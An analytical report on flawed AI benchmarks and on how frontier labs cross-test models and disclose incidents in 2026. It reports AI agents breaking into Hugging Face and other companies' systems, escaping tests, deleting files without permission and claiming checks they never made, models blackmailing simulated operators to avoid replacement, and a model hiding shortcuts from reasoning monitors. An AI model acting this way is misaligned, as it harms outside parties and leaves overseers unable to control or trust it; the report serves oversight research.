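SWE-bench Verified probably caught on because its tasks resembled paid work, software could score the answers automatically, and the result was a single percentage that fitted into a product announcement. By 2026, almost all frontier developers reported a score, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Developers usually tested their own models, so Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a rare full run by the benchmark's own maintainers.

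### What the audit found

By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of problems.

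| What the engineers found | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests required details that the description left out | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests checked extra features that the description left out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault | 56 | 40.6% |

In one faulty problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation". The description didn't include that name, so a model that fixed the bug with a differently named function failed. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

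OpenAI chose to audit the problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of 500 would be faulty, or 16.4%. That is still well above the earlier estimate of 5 to 10% from Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models.

If nobody could solve those 82 problems from the description alone, a model relying only on the description could score at most 83.6%. The leading models were less than three points below that, so either they had solved almost all the fair problems or they were passing some unfair ones. OpenAI found signs that they were passing unfair ones, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

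The likely explanation is contamination. The tests for one problem required a new setting that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled which software version had introduced the setting and concluded that the hidden tests would check for it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the official fix, including the line numbers, when given only a problem's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the most serious cases for leaks.

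This is good evidence that all three were trained on some of the answers. But OpenAI didn't publish how many problems each one had memorized, so nobody can work out how many points to subtract. The evidence also doesn't show that anyone cheated. The problems come from well-known public code, which labs have good reasons to train on, and OpenAI had warned in 2024 that contamination was likely.

Contamination and faulty tests also make each other worse. Overly strict tests reject correct fixes that differ from the official one, but a model that remembers the official fix passes, so these problems reward memory more than skill.

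### Two benchmarks dropped in five months

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified, published the audit and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It could not withdraw SWE-bench Verified, because anyone could download it. A lab that quietly drops a popular test looks as if it is hiding a bad score, but the audit gave other labs a respectable reason to stop using it. The audit was more convincing because it implicated OpenAI's own model. Recommending a replacement also allowed labs to move to the same benchmark without anyone ordering them to.

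Not everyone stopped using SWE-bench Verified at once. Epoch AI upgraded its software for running the benchmark in the same month and still publishes results, although its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

SWE-bench Pro, the new focal point, didn't last long either. In eight months, the best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited these tasks too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249. Contamination was rarer than in SWE-bench Verified, but some tests were now lenient enough to let incomplete fixes pass. According to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July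 and did not name a replacement. OpenAI asked for new benchmarks written from scratch by experienced programmers.

OpenAI uses these scores in safety decisions, so the errors affect those decisions as well as marketing. Overly strict tests could lead it to underestimate what a model can do and take too few precautions. Lenient tests and contamination have the opposite effect, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

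### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

One way to avoid contamination is to keep asking new questions. Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023, does this by taking questions from the public. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

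Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a formula that people also use to rank sports teams. Each AI model gets a rating *R*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

With equal ratings, each model has a 50% chance. A model that is 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time.

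To turn votes into ratings, the calculation runs in reverse. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The gaps are then

400 × log₁₀(64/36) ≈ 100 points and 400 × log₁₀(60/40) ≈ 70 points.

A is therefore about 170 points above C and should beat it about 73% of the time, even if no voter has compared the two directly. With hundreds of models, the results are never this consistent, so a computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely.

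The method assumes that a chain of matches connects all the models and that if A is better than B and B is better than C then A is better than C. It also assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. Singh and colleagues argued that Arena had broken this last assumption by letting companies choose which results to publish.

### Publishing the best of 27 versions

Singh and colleagues studied about two million votes on 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 versions of its models anonymously in early 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten, and academic labs none. A company could release the version that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished.

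Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with models on the leaderboard. As an experiment, Cohere entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Cohere also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

Choosing the best score can raise the result through luck or through real differences between versions. The table separates the two, using illustrative numbers. In the middle columns, all versions are equally good and Arena's measurement error has a standard deviation of 11 points, which is about what Cohere's margins of error imply. In the last two columns, the versions also truly differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so the combined standard deviation is √(11² + 20²) ≈ 23 points. The best of 27 normally distributed scores is on average 2.0 standard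 deviations above the mean, which is 22 points for equally good versions and about 46 for different ones.

| Versions tested | Identical versions: gain at first | After many new votes | Different versions: gain at first | After many new votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| 10 | 17 | 0 | 35 | 27 |
| 27 | 22 | 0 | 46 | 35 |

New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, because the chosen version is no more likely than the others to be lucky the second time. The gain from picking a version that voters really prefer remains.

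Arena replied that the gain from luck was small, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it soon disappears. This is plausible because more votes reduce the error. Arena also objected, fairly, that Singh and colleagues' simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. These figures can't both be right under the same assumptions, because testing more versions should produce a larger gain.

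Arena also said that the two scores for Cohere's identical models had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can benefit from noise if it sees several scores and publishes the highest.

Whether the lasting part of the gain is a problem depends on what the rating is for. Arena argued that it is good to help companies find their best model, but its ranking measures which answers visitors like most, and visitors may prefer confident or friendly answers to correct ones. Meta's top-ranked Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to voters and differed from the version people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena would add the downloadable version to the ranking.

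Willison thought Arena's reply to the study missed the main point, that hiding lower scores encourages companies to game the ranking. Hiding them also deprives the public of useful information. If 26 versions scored poorly and one scored well, a reader would want to know that before trusting the company's next model.

The two sides also disagreed about who benefits from the votes and questions that the public provides for free. Arena disputed the claim that open models made up only about 9% of its data and gave a figure of 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how each side defined "open". Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that have downloadable weights but are otherwise less open, for a total of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Google and OpenAI still received about 40% of the data between them.

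When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. The experiment still suggests that a company can train for Arena's kind of question, even if the questions never repeat.

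### What Arena changed

LMArena (2025) revised its policy within weeks. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the released version's score would be "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models, because Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, while the official list had 47.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) went further. Any model a company has tested in secret now has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive, however many versions the company tried. A company that wants a ranking before general release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

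These changes deal with luck and substitution but not with hidden scores. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several versions and see the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to a fixed number of versions, such as three at a time, but Arena has done neither. In 2025 Arena promised to release all the votes behind its public ranking, but in its 2026 policies it promises only a fraction of its data.

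Arena is less independent than it was as a university project. It raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation in January 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) describes its business as helping AI developers test their models. It therefore has a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive to the companies it ranks. But it also needs the public to trust the ranking and keep voting, which may explain why it responded to criticism.

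### Why companies publish fewer safety scores

No safety test has become a focal point the way SWE-bench Verified did. Stanford HAI looked for results from nine safety and responsibility benchmarks in the announcements of seven leading models and found that most were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 came with results for more than two, and only GPT-5.2 had a published score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks. Most labs test for safety internally but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

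This is partly because safety is harder to score. Stanford HAI points out that a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that the knowledge a model needs to teach chemistry can also help someone cause harm, so the right answer depends on who is asking and why. But jailbreak resistance is easier to compare across products, and most labs don't publish common scores for that either.

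Commercial incentives probably explain much of the rest. Suppose a lab gains 5 in sales if it beats its rivals on a coding test and loses 1 if it trails them. If *p* is its chance of beating them, publishing is worthwhile when

5*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 17%.

On a jailbreak test, the stakes may be reversed. Few customers choose a chatbot because it resists jailbreaks slightly better, but a bad result makes news. If a win brings 1 and a defeat costs 5, the lab should publish only when

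*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 83%.

A lab that sees its score before deciding whether to release it can do even better by publishing only the good results. The published safety scores are then likely to be flattering.

When nearly every lab leaves out a safety score, customers can't use a missing score to tell an unsafe model from an ordinary one, so labs aren't pushed to publish. In theory, customers should be suspicious of a lab that doesn't publish. If the safest lab publishes its score, the second safest should too, so that nobody mistakes it for the worst, and so on down the list. Something like this happens with coding tests, because customers notice when a well-known score is missing.

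### AILuminate and rankings by outsiders

A consortium can help companies adopt a safety test together. MLCommons, whose members include technology companies and universities, developed AILuminate, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation. Models get one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". Grades are less precise than percentages, but they give companies less opportunity to boast about small differences in performance.

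In ordinary use, most of the leading systems were rated "Good" or "Very Good". Nearly every system scored lower in a separate trial version that used jailbreak attempts, in some cases by a full grade. MLCommons named the models in the first test but identified those in the second only by number, because it was still a beta version. Anonymity may have been necessary to get companies to take part, but it meant that customers could compare models only on the easier test.

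Stanford's HELM Safety, another collection of safety tests, now barely distinguishes between models. Most of those released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. Companies can publish such scores with little risk, but customers don't learn much from them.

Outsiders don't need a company's consent to test a model that is already on sale. The Center for AI Safety ranks leading models on six tests for high-risk behaviour and runs all the tests itself, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. FAR.AI announced a ranking of models' safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In November 2026 Arena published an alignment ranking of 27 models, based on 90,000 sessions in which people used AI agents for real work. Some of the agents deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't. With rankings like these, a lab can no longer hide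 a bad result by not publishing it, although outsiders still can't test unreleased models.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

Even a score that everyone publishes may not measure what its name suggests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If so, a company could train a larger model, see its safety score rise and advertise this as safety research, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

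The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

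For this they used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. With *n* models and a difference of *d* between a model's two ranks, and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose the five most capable models, in order, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth in safety. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so Σ*d*² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

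Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues counted Chatbot Arena as a test of alignment with human preferences and found that it had a correlation of 0.62 with capability. MT-Bench, in which an AI judge scores conversations, had a correlation of 0.79. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench was no more distinct from them than they were from each other.

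A test can correlate highly with capability and still measure something about safety. A more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes, and a rich lab may spend more on both capability and safety. Ren and colleagues make the narrower and more convincing argument that if a score rises whenever models get larger, it can't show that a company's safety work achieved anything extra. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability, and they warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

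*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a later paper on AI agents, concludes that their capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduces their vulnerability more than general improvement would. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and cites early evidence that more capable agents are sometimes easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. Safetywashing is less of a concern on tests where more capable models score lower.

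The scoring rule can also affect whether safety appears to rise with capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, while the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU scores.

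F1 has a more embarrassing weakness too. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its score is

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69.

That beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, even though the program never looks at a record.

Which models look safe also depends on the test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it was the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge, getting only 4% of them right. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it lacked the skill to finish the harmful tasks, since the score doesn't distinguish between refusing and failing.

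Some disagreement is reasonable, because the two tests measure different behaviour. But *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that even safety tests meant to measure the same concept did not rank models in similar orders, while capability tests did. This makes it harder for companies to agree on a safety test, and each can more easily find one on which its model does well.

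### Marker strings, secret questions and retirement

Benchmark developers have a few informal ways to keep their tests out of training data. The simplest is to put a marker in every file, often called a canary string, which is a random sequence of characters long enough that it would not appear elsewhere by chance. A lab can then search its training data for the marker and delete every file that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the marker, that is evidence that the lab did not filter those files out.

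OpenAI recommends that labs respect these markers strictly, but the markers work only if every lab does so and nobody copies the questions without them. They could not have protected SWE-bench Verified, because its bug reports and fixes were already public in the original projects, without markers, before anyone made a benchmark of them.

Keeping the questions secret gives better protection. OpenAI now uses privately written tasks for some of its tests, though it says this takes a lot of resources. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks because it could read them. If a private benchmark is just as faulty, only its owners can find out.

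Secret questions do not stay completely secret either, because a company that runs its own model receives every question a tester sends to it. On Arena, a company collects more questions with each extra version it enters. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, entering three versions instead of one raised Cohere's share of the questions from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena's constant supply of new questions prevents models from memorising answers in advance, but companies can also use those questions as training material.

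The last resort is to retire the benchmark. This worked for SWE-bench Verified insofar as OpenAI, its co-creator, persuaded people that the scores had lost their meaning. But that took 18 months from the release, and people relied on the scores in the meantime. Each retirement also breaks the record of progress, because a score of 80% on the old test can't be compared with 23% on the new one.

AI may make it possible to retire benchmarks earlier. OpenAI's agents could run the code, read the tests and study failed attempts for hundreds of SWE-bench Pro tasks, which had previously required several large human review campaigns. If developers did this before releasing a benchmark, they could remove many of the faulty problems before anyone published a score.

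## How frontier labs test each other's models and report incidents

Anyone can benchmark a model that is on sale, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test it before release or to see what the developer's AI agents do inside the company. Frontier labs have little commercial reason to reveal this information to competitors, but they have tested one another's models, set up a private channel for warnings and let in a few outside investigators. Since July 2026 they have also published a series of embarrassing reports about their own agents.

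### OpenAI and Anthropic swap tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the filters wouldn't interfere with the tests. They published their results together in late August in two reports, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated situations that gave a model an opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI ran several of its internal tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also tested its own models for comparison.

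| Tester | Behaviour | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping with misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often than o3 or Claude |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) | Every model except o3 had some trouble with it |
| Anthropic | Blackmailing a simulated operator to avoid replacement | Models from both companies sometimes tried it |
| OpenAI | Putting the developer's instructions before the user's | Claude did slightly better than o3 |
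| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Avoiding false statements | Claude made fewer, but declined to answer up to 70% of the questions |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared to be seriously misaligned, though models did help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

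The result on false statements doesn't show which company's models were better. Suppose a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while a bolder one answers 95 and gets 45 right and 50 wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs *c*, the cautious model does better when

15 − 15*c* > 45 − 50*c*, or *c* > 0.86.

A lawyer checking a citation would probably prefer the cautious model, while someone looking for ideas would prefer the bolder one. The exchange made it easy to see that the two labs had made different choices about how cautious a model should be.

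Testing each other's models also has an advantage over in-house testing, because a lab tends to fix the problems that its own tests reveal. Its models may then do well on those tests without being safer in general. The lab has had less chance to fit its models to a rival's tests. Both companies also published results favorable to the other, which neither had a commercial reason to invent. Anthropic, for example, found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall.

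But the exchange covered only models the public could already use, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Swapping unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would also show a competitor what was coming. Relations between the two companies were already delicate, and soon after the tests Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of use. They do not appear to have published a second exchange. Labs can still test rival products without an agreement, as Amazon did when it found the jailbreak in Fable 5, but then they usually have to work with the safeguards on.

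### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability could be a jailbreak or a way to corrupt a model's training data.

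About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* described a working system for sharing information about risks to public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional hearing in June 2026 that it maintained a private channel for this purpose (Meserole 2026, written testimony). Outsiders can't check how many warnings have gone through the channel or whether any lab fixed something as a result.

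Game theory gives some reason to expect members to use it. Suppose two labs each gain 1 every time both share what they know. A lab that listens but shares nothing gains 2 once, after which the other lab stops sharing and both get 0. If *q* is the chance that there will be another round each time, a lab that always shares can expect a total of

1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1 / (1 − *q*).

This is more than 2 if *q* is above 50%. The Forum's members expect to deal with one another for years, so *q* should be high.

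The other lab has to notice when somebody holds back, which is difficult. Ostrom's farmers could do this easily, but a lab that keeps quiet about a new jailbreak looks exactly like a lab that hasn't found one. The Forum's agreement therefore probably works best for warnings that do the sender little harm, such as news of an outside group attacking everyone's models, and less well for getting a lab to disclose a problem of its own.

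Fear of lawsuits may also discourage sharing, and competition authorities are wary of private talks among rivals. In an issue brief from May, Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections. The brief separates voluntary sharing from formal incident reporting. In voluntary sharing, a lab might privately tell a government agency about a new capability or early red-team findings, on terms that suit both.

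### Testing by permission

METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon tests, also assesses risks inside the labs. It accepts no funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. The companies therefore have little financial leverage over METR, but they can still withhold access to their models.

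The most ambitious of these assessments so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI agents internally. METR assessed whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down, and it expected this to change within months.

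METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company decided which of its secrets could appear in the public version. No company could veto the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But a company could drop out without any announcement until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell from the public report whether a fifth company joined, read a damning private report and left.

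METR was unusually open about the other compromises it made. It mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main question. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected these decisions. Readers can probably trust what the report includes, but drawing conclusions from its omissions is riskier.

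AISI also depends on the labs' permission, even though it is a government body. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading AI companies backed government testing of new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not yet let AISI do this. But later that year, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. No British law required either company to agree, so a lab that disliked the results could refuse the next time.

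Some labs have since let outsiders attack their internal defences. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its staff tried to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. A similar three-week test at OpenAI followed in October, run by one person from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research. Both tests revealed new weaknesses that an outsider could not have found through a commercial product, because customers never encounter the monitoring systems.

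### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that its models had carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

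Accounts differ on who found out first. OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the strange behaviour and that Hugging Face had separately detected and stopped it before the two teams got in touch (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*). Reuters' sources said that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until after Hugging Face had contained it, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. If the sources are right, OpenAI learned of the attack because Hugging Face decided to publish.

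Over the next three months other labs reported incidents of their own.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic makes the first of its disclosures |
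| August | Meta confirms that one of its models entered another company's systems |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports on Hugging Face |
| September | Google confirms that Gemini entered three companies' systems, and the Australian government learns of the June breach |
| 9 October | Anthropic reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The company blamed the set-up only partly. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.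 British government testers reported a separate case involving one of Anthropic's models.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026) reported that the other two labs, Meta and Google, had confirmed the hacks.

Each disclosure may have prompted the next. Anthropic's first came nine days after OpenAI's, and a lab that had just read about the attack on Hugging Face had good reason to search its own records. The timing of OpenAI's disclosures also supports this. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Most of these cases therefore happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became public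 after it, which suggests that the attack led OpenAI to search its old records, or at least to publish what it found there.

The evidence that companies influenced each other is weaker. Several labs were running similar tests with similarly capable models, so they could have had similar accidents and reported them at about the same time anyway. They were also under pressure from journalists and politicians. But a first disclosure does make the second easier, whatever prompts it, because the second lab doesn't stand alone. No lab had admitted before July that its model had broken into another company, and by September four had.

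The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The public can follow some incidents without relying on the labs through the AI Incident Database, which lists the Hugging Face attack as number 1604 and collects the companies' statements alongside press reports.

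### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI asked METR to investigate, on terms that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers were to spend two days at OpenAI's premises at the end of July. In their first draft, they questioned how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back in August. They noted in their second draft that the data were still incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and offered more data. They spent six days there in total and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written.

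They found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and these agents often made mistakes.

OpenAI chose the investigators' questions and the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July. It did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where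 they noted it.

OpenAI's own investigation found that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack, because models sometimes earned rewards after using methods that OpenAI had not intended (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). METR's investigators were not asked to examine earlier incidents from training, how OpenAI had conducted its investigation, or how it planned to prevent another attack. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, so the public has to rely on the company's account of these points.

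METR has asked for much more in future, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. But it can't push too hard, because a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators after the next serious incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that this concern affected their drafting, but they stood by their findings. The two extra visits are a good sign, because they show that an investigator who plans to report gaps in the data publicly can sometimes get a company to fill them.

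### Three dismissals

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation. In early October 2026, the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed him and two colleagues who worked on safety, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not describe them or connect them to METR or Hugging Face.

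The three give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

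In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, which they called unprecedented. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

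Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the evidence OpenAI says it has. A company may have good reasons not to publish details of an employee's misconduct, and the three have obvious reasons to defend themselves. Both accounts could also be partly true, because someone can share more than a policy allows while sincerely trying to help an investigation. But if the rules were unclear, that was a serious mistake. An investigator on site for six days depends on employees to explain the data and point out what is missing, so they need to know in advance what they may say.

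California's frontier AI law protects safety staff who report certain dangers to the authorities or to people with responsibility inside the company. It does not clearly cover a conversation with METR. The three feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work, and urged the company to keep chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring systems on 22 October, so cooperation had not stopped entirely, but much of the three-week test may have taken place before the dismissals.

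As part of a wider effort to keep models open to monitoring, labs have an informal norm against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, because the model may learn to hide a bad plan instead of dropping it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google disclosed that it had accidentally broken this norm in one training run, with a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

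### Who had to be told, and when

OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Other victims waited much longer to learn what had happened. The Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

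Coordinated disclosure offers little guidance when a lab's agent enters someone else's system, because it relies on whoever finds a problem wanting the owner to know. The lab has the best evidence of what happened, but it is also at fault and so may not want to tell the owner.

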